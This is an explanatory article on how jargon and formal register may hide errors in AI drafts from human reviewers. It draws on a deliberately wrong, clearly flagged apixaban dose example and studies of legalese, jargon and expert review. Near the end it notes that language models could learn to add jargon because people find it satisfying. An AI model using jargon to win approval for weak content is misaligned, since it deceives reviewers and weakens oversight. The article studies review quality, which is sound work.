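# Professional jargon, formal register and undetected errors in AI output

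## What formal register is and how it could hide an error

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, can produce a contract clause, a discharge note or a grant report in the style a professional would use. They also make mistakes, so many organisations have a reviewer, such as a lawyer, a nurse, an editor or a second AI system, check a draft before anyone relies on it. Whatever the models' error rate, a reviewer might approve a wrong statement in specialist wording that they would have rejected in ordinary words.

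A register is the variety of language that people use in a given setting, with its own vocabulary, grammar and layout. T. B. W. Reid introduced the term in 1956, and other linguists adopted it in the 1960s to distinguish how language varies with its use from how it varies with its user, as in regional dialect. A doctor uses one register in a patient's chart and another when she writes to her sister. Registers have no agreed boundaries, and "formal" covers a range from the impersonal prose of a statute to the clipped notes of a hospital ward. Jargon is narrower than register and means the technical terms and fixed phrases of a profession, whether or not precision requires them. Plain language means wording and structure that let the intended readers find, understand and use what they need.

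### One wrong dose, written twice

Doctors prescribe apixaban, an anti-clotting drug, to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. The drug's US label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2025), recommends 5 mg twice daily for most of these patients and 2.5 mg twice daily for some who are older, lighter or kidney-impaired. Every other group on the label also takes it twice daily, so "once a day" is wrong for any patient.

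Suppose a model drafts the instruction with "once daily" where it should say "twice daily". In clinical shorthand it might read "apixaban 5 mg PO OD for NVAF", where PO means "by mouth", OD means "once daily" and NVAF is the heart condition. In plain words it might read "Take one 5 mg apixaban tablet by mouth once a day to lower your risk of stroke." The correct shorthand for "twice daily" is BD, so the error is a single letter. In the plain version the error is the word "once", which a patient could compare with the leaflet in the box.

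Prescribers do make this mistake. *Etiology of Ischemic Strokes of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Purrucker, Hölscher and colleagues, 2020) examined people who had a stroke while on anticoagulants and came to a Heidelberg hospital. Among 187 patients on the newer drugs with complete medication schedules, four had been prescribed apixaban once a day instead of twice. The study could not show that a dosing error caused any particular stroke, and it did not look at how the prescriptions were worded. *Medication errors associated with direct-acting oral anticoagulants* (Alrowily, Jalal and colleagues, 2021) collected error reports from two Saudi hospitals and the national regulator. In 23 of the 134 reports that concerned apixaban, the prescriber had chosen the wrong frequency. These reports cover only errors that someone noticed, so we can't tell much from them about how many others got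 through.

Shorthand can also cause errors when it is used correctly. ISMP (2024), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, lists abbreviations that have led to harmful or potentially harmful errors. The list includes OD, meant as "daily", because staff have read it as "right eye" (*oculus dexter*) and put oral liquids into patients' eyes. ISMP advises writing "daily" instead. Misreading a correct instruction is a different failure from overlooking a wrong one during review. ISMP acknowledges that people still use abbreviations because they save time, fit into small spaces and help avoid misspellings.

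### Why the wording might matter

The most obvious way formal register could hide an error is by making the text harder to understand. A reviewer who has to work out what a sentence means has less attention left for whether it is true, and one who cannot work it out cannot check it. Difficulty may also affect how readers see themselves. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (Fort and Shulman, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read a science message either with jargon or in simpler words. The simpler version was easier to read, and people who found the reading easier were more inclined to call themselves a "science person". It seems plausible that a reviewer who feels unqualified will defer to the writer.

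Readers may also take jargon as a sign that the writer knows the subject. The philosopher Moldovan (2022), in *Technical Language as Evidence of Expertise*, analyses cases where a speaker tries to pass for an expert by using terms the audience is known not to understand. One example is a neck cream advertisement that promises to "increase prolyl hydroxylase activity by 381%". The content need not change much, as when "You seem to have caught a cold" becomes "You have symptoms of a viral infectious disease of the upper respiratory tract." Moldovan's account depends on the speaker's intention, which a language model may lack, but the reader can draw the same inference either way. The inference is weak because, as Moldovan notes, command of a field's vocabulary is at most evidence that someone can converse with its specialists, which people can do without being able to solve the field's problems.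 He also reports a reviewer's suggestion that novices may know they cannot judge the subject but not realise that they also cannot judge who is using its jargon competently.

This matters less for an expert reviewer, because terms like "upper respiratory tract" will not impress her. But correct professional form suggests that a colleague wrote the text, so she may trust it as she would trust a colleague.

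A technical term can also take the place of a reason. Suppose the apixaban draft adds, "Once-daily dosing is appropriate given the drug's pharmacokinetic profile." Readers may assume that the phrase refers to a known fact that settles the question. In plain words, the sentence becomes "Once a day is enough because of how the body handles the drug", and a reader would naturally ask how the body handles it. The answer counts against the draft, because the FDA label gives apixaban a half-life of about 12 hours, so only roughly a quarter of a dose would remain when the next was due. Neither version of the sentence gives a reason, but the omission is easier to miss in the formal one.

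Finally, familiar phrasing is easy to skim. Someone who reads prescriptions all day takes in "5 mg PO BD" as a single unit and may see BD where the page has OD. The problem here is that the text is too easy to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and readers also use it as a cue to a text's truth or quality. *Processing of veracity cues* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements printed in black or yellow on white. People judged the legible black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the yellow ones at chance level. Fort and Shulman describe a study in which researchers asked how many animals Moses took on the ark. People were more likely to notice that the question should have said Noah when it was printed in a font that was hard to read.

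Psychologists dispute whether hard-to-read print makes people reason more carefully, so the font studies are weak evidence. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, a 2013 reply in that debate, separates the ease of reading a problem from the ease with which an answer comes to mind, and argues that the two affect later thinking differently. Ease also doesn't always make people careless. Fort and Shulman gave 1,019 people an easy or a hard task, such as reading a message in simple or pedantic words, and then had them sort true statements from false ones. Ease was associated with greater confidence in following current events, which was in turn associated with better sorting. However, they varied the task people did beforehand, not the wording of the statements people judged.

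These mechanisms do not all apply to the same reader. Outsiders read jargon slowly and insiders read it quickly, so a patient might miss a wrong dose because she cannot understand the line, while a pharmacist might miss it because she reads too fast.

There is also a decent case that formal wording helps experts notice errors. A pharmacist has seen "apixaban" followed by "BD" (twice a day) so many times that she may quickly notice "OD" (once a day) in its place, whereas a friendly paragraph puts the frequency somewhere she is not used to looking. Plain wording can also remove the detail that reveals the error. "Take your blood thinner once a day" is impossible to check because it doesn't name the drug, and patients take some blood thinners once a day and others twice. If experts notice errors best in their own register, rewriting everything for the general reader would make review worse.

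A reviewer may also miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias doesn't depend on register, since it could occur when the output is only a number. In practice, its effect is hard to separate from that of wording, because models that people have come to trust also write well. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports on a study of nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for diagnosing skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect shrank sharply with clinical training but did not disappear. The tool's explanations were in plain language, so prose can persuade people of a wrong answer without jargon.

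### The experiment that would settle it

Records from real workplaces cannot separate these causes, because formal texts tend to deal with harder matters than plain ones and have different writers and readers. An experiment with planted errors would settle the question. Researchers would put mistakes into a text on purpose and measure whether reviewers find them.

The researchers would take a set of documents, such as discharge instructions, and write each in two registers, with independent experts confirming that both versions assert the same things. They would then put the same errors into both. Expert reviewers would be randomly assigned one register and given equal time, the same reference works and the same statement about who or what wrote the text, so that automation bias affects both groups equally. The reviewers must be able to find the errors in principle, since a layperson who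 misses a wrong dose in both versions can't show whether the wording matters. The documents also need many correct statements, to expose reviewers who find every error by flagging every line.

In *Eclipsing Expertise*, Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026) plan to show each expert one version of an AI decision-support system's output. The versions differ in how fluent the wording is, but all contain the same analysis, including one deliberate logical error. The researchers hypothesize that when the AI's language matches what experts expect, it creates an illusion of good reasoning and the experts stop checking.

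The experiment has no published results as of early December 2026. The abstract lists "expected contributions" but no findings, which is consistent with its being an Emergent Research Forum paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems, held in Reno that August. *AMCIS 2026* (2026), the AIS call for papers, lists these papers separately from full papers. Essaied and colleagues' design also differs from the ideal test because it varies eloquence, which overlaps with professional register but is not the same. A ward note, for example, can be thoroughly formal without being eloquent. The abstract also mentions only one error and no error-free version for comparison. If fewer experts flagged the error in the fluent version, it would be unclear whether they had missed it or had become less inclined to object to anything.

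### Seeing an error and being willing to flag it

Signal detection theory, a set of methods from the study of perception, separates those two explanations using two numbers from each group of reviewers. The hit rate, or detection rate, is the share of errors they flag. The false alarm rate is the share of correct statements they flag as wrong.

The underlying picture is that every statement gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. Wrong statements arouse more of it on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to flag. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a proportion into a number of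 standard deviations:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

In an invented example, reviewers of the plain version catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the correct statements. Since z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) about −1.28, d' is 1.53 and c is 0.51. Reviewers of the formal version catch only 45% of the errors, but they also raise fewer false alarms, 5%. The lower catch rate alone would look like a clear loss of vigilance. The table compares these results with another possible outcome for the formal version.

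| Invented result | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Formal wording, fewer flags of every kind | 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| Formal wording, fewer hits only | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |

In the middle row, sensitivity (d') has barely changed, but the criterion has risen from about 0.5 to 0.9. These reviewers can tell errors from correct statements about as well as before, but they are less willing to flag statements as wrong. In the bottom row, the detection rate is the same 45%, but d' has dropped, so the reviewers are worse at telling errors from correct statements. Readers of a study that reported only the detection rate could not tell which change had occurred.

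The mechanisms should affect d' and c differently. Text that is hard to understand, or so familiar that reviewers skim it, should lower d'. Trust in a writer who seems competent should mainly raise c. Automation bias might also raise c, but if it stops people from checking altogether, d' falls too. The remedies also differ. An employer can ask reluctant reviewers to flag more freely and accept the extra false alarms. Reviewers who cannot see the error need a different text, or more time and better references.

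The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width, and it fails if a group flags everything or nothing, because z is then infinite. It also doesn't show whether a higher criterion is worse. In a document of 1,000 statements with 20 errors, the reviewers in the top row would catch 12 errors and raise 98 false alarms, and those in the middle row would catch 9 and raise 49. Halving the false alarms might justify missing three more errors if they are misplaced commas, but it would not if one of them is in the dose of apixaban.

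## How well lawyers read contract language

In a series of experiments since 2021, the cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson have found that lawyers read contracts better than other people do. They also found that the usual wording makes contracts harder to read even for lawyers, who read them for a living.

### What makes a contract hard to read

*Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other genres of written and spoken English, using about 10 million words of text. The contracts used rare words, passive verbs and non-standard capitals far more often. They also had far more centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another instead of at its edge or in a separate sentence.

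The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* discusses an example sentence about severance pay. The sentence begins "In the event that any payment or benefit by the Company", followed by a 22-word bracket that defines these payments, including payments under another section, as the "Total Payments". The rest of the condition, "would be subject to excise tax", comes after the bracket and is followed by the consequence, "the cash severance payments shall be reduced". Of the sentence's 47 words, 25 stand between "benefit" and its verb, "would be".

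The reader has to remember half a condition while reading a definition she doesn't need yet. The sentence also uses "hereof" and "hereinafter", which are rare outside legal writing, and the passive "shall be reduced", which doesn't say who will do the reducing. To fix the sentence, the Texas article moves the definition into a second sentence and leaves nearly everything else unchanged, including "hereinafter".

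If the drafter of the original had mistakenly typed "would not be subject", the company would have to cut the severance pay when the tax did not apply. A reader who had forgotten the start of the sentence by the end of the bracket might well miss the mistake.

In two experiments with 184 people, Martínez and colleagues found that readers recalled and understood less of the excerpts that contained these features. Centre-embedding seems to cause the most difficulty. *What did I sign?* (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues, 2021) had already found that it hindered recall more than the passive voice did. Martínez's doctoral thesis, *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (2024), concludes that the difficulty comes largely from the limits of working memory and not merely from a lack of legal knowledge. If so, a glossary would help with words like "lessor" (landlord) but not with sentences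 like the one about severance pay.

Some legal terms should stay because a substitute might change the meaning or need many more words. There may be few such terms. The Texas article cites a study of a standard real-estate purchase agreement, which found that courts had interpreted or defined only 3% of the agreement's words.

### The same contracts in two versions

*Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023) tested how well US lawyers recalled and understood contract excerpts. The three researchers wrote each excerpt in two versions with the same meaning, one in dense legal style and one simplified. They recruited 105 lawyers, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. No lawyer saw both versions of the same excerpt, according to Transblawg's *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), a legal translator's post about the paper. The researchers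 classed about half of the lawyers as "fancy", meaning that they had graduated from a top-25 law school or worked at a top-200 firm.

MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports how much of the content people recalled. The figures for laypeople come from the 2022 study, which used the same tasks.

| Readers | Legal style | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | about 45% | more than 50% |
| Laypeople | about 38% | 45% to 50% |

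Lawyers also understood the simplified versions better than the dense ones. NAPCO's *Why is legalese so bewildering?* (2023) points out that laypeople who read simplified contracts remembered them as well as lawyers remembered the dense ones, and understood them almost as well. On these figures, simplifying a contract helps a layperson's recall about as much as being a lawyer does. This comparison is rough because lawyers differ from other people in more than legal training and the two groups took part in separate studies.

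Gibson says that lawyers have "a much harder time with the legalese", which seems a little strong for a gain in recall of somewhat more than five percentage points. Still, the lawyers did worse with the harder version, as the laypeople had. Experts may skim a familiar prescription, but that explanation doesn't fit these contracts well, because readers have to work out each long sentence afresh.

This evidence does not show that lawyers miss more errors in legal style, because the researchers planted no errors and did not ask anyone to look for any. Recall is a poor substitute for error detection, since a reviewer has the contract in front of her and can reread a clause she has forgotten. Comprehension is a better one. I read the evidence as suggesting that legal style modestly reduces sensitivity to errors (d'), but a lawyer who knows she is checking a difficult text may also slow down and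 offset that loss.

Real contracts contain many mistakes. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar told Scientific American that his iTunes contract was full of typos and grammatical errors. Hoffman's *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* suggests that much of the sloppiness in consumer contracts accumulates through mindless copying. Such errors may have gone unnoticed because nobody checked the text, so they are weak evidence that the wording hid them.

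In the second experiment, another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the excerpts and judged the simplified versions better overall, more appropriate in style and just as enforceable. The lawyers also thought clients would be more likely to sign the simplified versions, and said they would be more likely to hire the person who wrote them. This counts against the idea that professional wording makes a text seem more trustworthy to a colleague. However, the lawyers were giving opinions about style, and someone who dislikes legalese could still check a draft less carefully when it is written that way.

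### Ken Adams's objections

Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting and teaches the subject, doesn't defend legalese, but he thinks the 2023 study is misleading. In Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, he mainly objects that the study's excerpts were unrepresentative. The paper prints one pair of excerpts, and the legal version contains "scienter", "inter se" and "hereinbefore". Adams searched the contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days and found these terms in 13, 21 and 201 respectively, while more than 9,000 contained "hereunder". He would call the legal version extreme legalese and the other version ordinary legalese.

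This is a good objection to the size of the effect. If lawyers rarely see such wording, the gap for an ordinary contract is probably smaller than the one the researchers measured. The objection does less to weaken the finding that wording matters at all, because the earlier experiments suggest that sentence structure does more harm than vocabulary, and Adams was judging from a single pair. There is also disagreement about how hard ordinary contracts are to read. In *The Readability of Contracts*, Arbel analyses 2 million contracts and disputes the claim that most adults cannot read them.

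Adams also objects to the question about enforceability, which he compares to asking whether the earth is flat. He argues that if both versions mean the same thing and the original raises no legal problem, the simplified one can't raise any either. He is right that the ratings don't show how a court would rule. But the researchers wanted to know why lawyers write as they do, and a lawyer who believed plain wording was risky would have a reason to avoid it, even if she was mistaken.

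Some lawyers do believe this. Jeremy Telman, a law professor, told Scientific American that changing language that courts have already interpreted is "rolling the dice". Martínez replied that if the language were really bulletproof, people might never have challenged it. I find Telman more convincing about phrases with a settled meaning, since the earlier dispute may have settled it.

The objection most relevant to missed errors is that the excerpts left out phrases whose meaning is disputed. Adams says that the worst legalese is confusing as well as wordy, and he lists phrases such as "time of the essence" and "consequential damages" that lead to disputes. The researchers could hardly have included them, because any simplified version would have had to pick one of the disputed meanings. But a reviewer may be especially likely to approve a wrong clause when she and the drafter understand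 a phrase in it differently, and the study provides no evidence about those cases.

Adams adds that averages hide differences between lawyers, some of whom are staunch traditionalists. This is fair, but it weakens the claims about lawyers' preferences more than it weakens the recall results. Adams sent Martínez a draft of his critique. Martínez replied that much of it looked "pretty reasonable", but he and his co-authors later decided not to comment.

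### Why people write like this

The 2023 paper considered five explanations for legalese. Lawyers might not realise how hard it is to read, might want to impress other lawyers, might be protecting their fees, might need complex language for complex ideas, or might be copying old documents. The researchers thought their results ruled out every explanation except copying. Adams disputes their rejection of the first explanation, because a lawyer can struggle with legalese herself and still misjudge how much harder it is for a client.

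In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) recruited 200 people online and gave each of them eight writing tasks, with no legal templates to work from. In some tasks they played a lawmaker writing a law against a crime such as arson or drunk driving, and in others they played a fiction writer writing a story about someone committing such a crime. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1% of the sentences in the laws and 5.8% of those in the stories.

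Stories and laws differ in many ways, so a second experiment used a closer comparison. Eighty people either wrote a law or described one unofficially, as a tour guide warning foreign visitors would. The shares were 54.6% for the laws and 25.7% for the descriptions. The tour guides had to convey the same crime and punishment, which suggests that much of the tangled writing in the laws was unnecessary.

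In half of the tasks in the first experiment, people wrote a short version and then received extra details to add. The researchers had suspected that centre-embedding builds up as drafters insert new conditions into old sentences, but editing made no significant difference. This doesn't rule out the earlier idea that lawyers reuse whole clauses from old contracts, which is a different process.

The researchers favor the "magic spell hypothesis". A law changes what people may do, much as a spell is supposed to change the world, and they think writers use a strange style to signal that power. In a pilot study, people rhymed in 58.8% of their sentences when they had to write a magic spell, compared with 1.8% when they wrote an account of an event involving one.

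In Adams Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, Adams suggests a simpler explanation, that people have seen turgid legal prose all their lives and were imitating it. The experiments can't separate the two explanations. Gibson's own summary in MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style* is that people follow "an implicit rule that this is how laws should sound", which fits either one. The difference may not matter much for AI drafts, because a language model trained on existing contracts would presumably write new ones in the same style, whatever the reason people first adopted it.

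For review, it matters more whether readers take the style as a sign of authority. *The socio-pragmatic function of linguistic complexity in the domain of law* reports an experiment in which people rated legal provisions that varied in syntax, jargon and the use of "shall". When the syntax was simple and "shall" was absent, they saw provisions with dense jargon as more authoritative. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, found something similar when they varied the wording of two court decisions. Complex language could make people less willing to accept the less polarising decision, while legal terms made them more willing.

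Long insertions in a sentence may make a reviewer less able to notice errors, while legal terms may make her more reluctant to object. If so, a reader who easily follows the structure of a contract with short sentences and plenty of Latin could still trust it too much. But these two experiments measured authority and acceptance, and the lawyers in the 2023 study were not impressed by legalese.

### Jargon and the verdicts of mock jurors

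Difficult wording can also make people more suspicious. Temple Law's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?* begins with a former prosecutor's memories of police witnesses, one of whom said that a suspect had "alighted from the vehicle". The article then turns to an experiment on jargon and jurors, Olivia Bullock's *Jargon, Fluency, and Judgment* (2026), which used an expert's testimony in a financial fraud case rather than police testimony.

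*Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study in which more than 1,000 people imagined they were on a jury and read testimony either with legal and financial jargon or in simpler words. Those who read the jargon found it harder to process and were more likely to vote guilty. They also felt less sure of their own performance and trusted the justice system less. Bullock's explanation is that people mistake the discomfort of struggling with a text for a sign that something is wrong with the defendant.

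A simpler reason for some of the extra guilty votes may be that the two versions differed in meaning. Temple Law describes the information in them as identical, but one lists "fraudulent conveyances" and the other "debt transfers". The plain version therefore omits "fraudulent", an important word in a fraud trial. It also replaces "embezzlement" with "theft", although embezzlement also involves a breach of trust. Such substitutions make it hard to tell how much of the effect came from difficulty and how much from the change in meaning.

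Even if difficulty explains the whole effect, the experiment shows only that jargon moved people towards one verdict, because it doesn't establish whether the defendant was guilty. Voting guilty is also different from flagging an error in the testimony, since a juror who is confused and blames the defendant may still accept everything the expert said. A reviewer of an AI draft has no defendant to blame, so she might blame the draft and flag more of it, or blame herself and flag less.

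## When technical terms cover gaps in scientific explanations

Difficult wording made Bullock's mock jurors more suspicious, but it can also make people satisfied with an explanation that gives no reason. The apixaban draft's defense of a wrong dose, which cited "the drug's pharmacokinetic profile", depended on this effect. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tested when and why this happens in nine experiments with 6,698 people. The participants were laypeople who rated explanations and were not asked to look for errors.

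### The crushed candy

Some hard candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. One explanation in the experiments was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light", which is circular because it only repeats what it should explain. A second version kept this wording but added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. A third replaced ordinary words with the technical terms: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

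Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, and light is an electromagnetic wave, so the terms sound relevant, but neither explains why crushing candy should make anything collide. In the full explanation, crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and its discharges supply energy that can re-emerge as visible light.

In three experiments, each with more than 700 people, Cruz and Lombrozo compared circular, partial and full explanations of the candy and two other phenomena. People rated how satisfying each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 7.

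| Explanation | Rating without jargon | Change with jargon added | Change with jargon substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 |
| Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 |
| Full | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 |

Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Adding it to the other explanations made no reliable difference, and replacing ordinary words with it made them less satisfying. People also found the jargon versions harder to understand, except for circular explanations with added jargon, where the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Replacing ordinary words with jargon therefore made circular explanations more satisfying even though people found them harder to understand.

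The circular explanations still scored lower than the full ones, but jargon cut the difference from about 1.6 points to about 0.8. This looks more like a loss of sensitivity (d') than a general reluctance to object, because more lenient readers would have rated the full explanations higher too. The table compares separate groups of people, but a later experiment with 1,014 people tested both kinds of explanation together. There, adding jargon raised the ratings of circular explanations by 0.80 points and barely changed those of full ones.

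These ratings don't measure how many errors people would overlook, because an explanation can lack a reason without saying anything false. But a reviewer who notices a missing reason is more likely to check the claim it was meant to support.

### How readers fill the gap

Cruz and Lombrozo argue that even laypeople can see the gap in a circular explanation when it is worded plainly, but assume that a technical term fills it. To test this, they asked people how much of the information needed for a complete explanation was missing from each one. They then used a mediation analysis to separate the part of jargon's effect that is explained by these perceived gaps from the rest.

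The arithmetic is simplest in an experiment where 1,012 people read mock social media posts containing circular explanations. Jargon lowered the rating of gaps by 0.44 points. When the analysis held jargon constant, each extra point of perceived gaps went with 0.65 points less satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

(−0.44) × (−0.65) ≈ 0.29

Perceived gaps could account for the whole effect, since the remainder was zero. In the 1,014-person experiment, they accounted for a little over half of it.

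The technical terms in the mock posts were invented. For example, an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases used "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis". Nobody could have known what "dryholysis" was, so the extra satisfaction did not come from understanding it.

The same people gave both ratings, which weakens the mediation analysis. Someone who liked an explanation for another reason might also have reported fewer gaps in it.

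Respect for the writer could be one such reason. Jargon did make people think the source was more expert, as Moldovan's account would predict. But it also did this for full explanations, which people did not rate as more satisfying, so perceived expertise can't be the main reason for the pattern. It might matter more in a real review, where approval may depend on trust as much as on satisfaction.

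Jargon also made people more likely to say they would ask an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. This is a sensible reaction, and perhaps an advantage over simple science writing, which can make readers overconfident. However, it only helps if the reader does ask someone.

### Asking the reader to explain

Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of exposing the gap. In the first, people rated an explanation and then tried to answer a follow-up question that required information from the full explanation. Circular explanations with jargon scored about 0.95 points higher than those without it before the question, and about 0.55 points higher afterwards. This is better evidence for the gap-filling account than the mediation analysis alone, because the researchers changed how large the gap seemed and satisfaction changed with it.

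In the second experiment, 512 people read two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, and then wrote their own. The advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to about 0.5, as ratings of the explanations with jargon dropped by 0.42 and ratings of the plain ones rose slightly. In both experiments, roughly half of the advantage remained after people wrote their own explanations.

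A reviewer of the apixaban draft could ask what in the drug's pharmacokinetic profile makes one dose a day enough. A pharmacist would look up the half-life and find that it counts against once-daily dosing. A layperson might find only that she can't answer, but that is still a good reason not to approve the sentence.

The writing experiment also suggests how jargon could spread from one reader to the next. Cruz and Lombrozo examined 374 people who had written good explanations. Only 22% of the explanations these people wrote after reading jargon contained jargon. Another 421 people then rated the new explanations without seeing the originals. Explanations that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain text, while those that dropped it had no reliable advantage. People who reused the terms may have been better at explaining, which could account for part of the difference.

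Cruz and Lombrozo warn that more informed or sceptical readers might question whether the jargon was relevant. They also suggest that language models could learn to include jargon because people like explanations that contain it, although they did not test any models.

### Neuroscientists and irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues tested how novices, students and experts judged explanations of psychological findings with and without irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. The bad one merely restated that people make mistakes about what others know. The researchers then added an irrelevant claim, based on brain scans, that the effect was due to circuits in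 the frontal lobe.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups (81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts) preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. The experts gave good explanations lower ratings when they included neuroscience. The students' results suggest that some training in a subject may not be enough to prevent the effect, though the group was small.

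Väth and colleagues then ran their own version online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, and experts liked the bad explanations less with it than without it.

However, the experts were not reliably better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants overall gave good explanations an average rating of 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and some experts gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3. This is the more worrying result for anyone who relies on expert review, because knowing a field seems to stop people from being impressed by its vocabulary, but they can still overlook a missing reason.

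The effect of jargon in these studies is also fairly fragile. Ratings in the online study differed about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations, so Cruz and Lombrozo's results, which come from five topics at most, should be treated with caution. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies that failed to reproduce the appeal of reductive jargon, meaning terms for smaller parts or more basic processes. However, Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect of neuroscience among laypeople. The effect is probably real, but small enough for individual studies to miss.

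### Experts in other fields

Many reviewers have to check passages outside their expertise. A lawyer may have to check a contract that contains an engineering specification. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested readers in a similar position by showing 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. He added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols matched nothing in either abstract.

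People rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher they rated the abstract with the equation than the one without.

| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The equation impressed people outside mathematics, science and technology. Those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences were closest to the subjects of the two abstracts, so they probably lacked the ability to read the equation rather than knowledge of the topic, though Eriksson did not test this directly. Experience of reading research did not help, since the equation impressed people who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. The medicine group had only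 16 people, too few to rule out an effect as large as the one among social scientists.

The most famous demonstration of this kind is the "Dr Fox" lecture of 1973. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor to speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the talk as a mixture of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes. The actor gave it three times, with half an hour of questions after each, to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. They rated it favourably, and none realised it was nonsense.

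The audience was highly educated but not in game theory, so the lecture doesn't show that specialists are easy to fool. It also can't show that the jargon fooled them. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, mentions the actor's warm smile, strong voice and excellent visual aids, any of which could have won them over.

*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) also weakened the claim that the audience thought they had learned something. The psychologists Peer and Babad showed students the original video. According to Education Week (2014), they reworded the questions from positive to negative and, in some conditions, warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. The students still gave Dr Fox good ratings, but when Peer and Babad asked them directly about learning, they did not believe they had learned anything. Favourable ratings are therefore poor evidence that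 people accepted what they heard.

Armstrong's own experiment tested specialists on their own subject. He rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing the content. He then asked 32 management professors, most of whom had refereed journal articles, to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 across the four papers, compared with 4.1 for the original wording.

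The professors in Armstrong's experiment seem to have penalised unusually simple prose rather than rewarded difficulty. Armstrong concluded that unintelligible writing impresses academics, but two of the papers also had a version that was harder than the original, and both harder versions scored slightly lower than the originals. By his readability index, the easy versions suited readers with about eight to ten years of schooling. That made them far simpler than any management journal, so they may have looked like the work of an outsider. The experiment was small, and the professors saw only the papers' conclusions, which gave them little besides the writing to judge. Still, it suggests that specialists may trust text more when it is in their usual register, unlike the lawyers who preferred simplified contracts.

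### When jargon makes people resist

Before her study of mock jurors, Olivia Bullock led an experiment in which jargon put readers off. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting, each with either ten technical terms or simpler equivalents. People found the jargon harder to read, and those who had more difficulty resisted the message more. For example, they were more likely to agree that the messages were "not very credible" or had tried to pressure them. They also saw the technologies as riskier and supported them less.

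Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term. The definitions did not make the text feel easier to read, perhaps because many people didn't use them. Bullock and colleagues did not measure how much people understood, so some may have resisted because they were confused. The link from difficulty to resistance is also a correlation between answers to the same survey.

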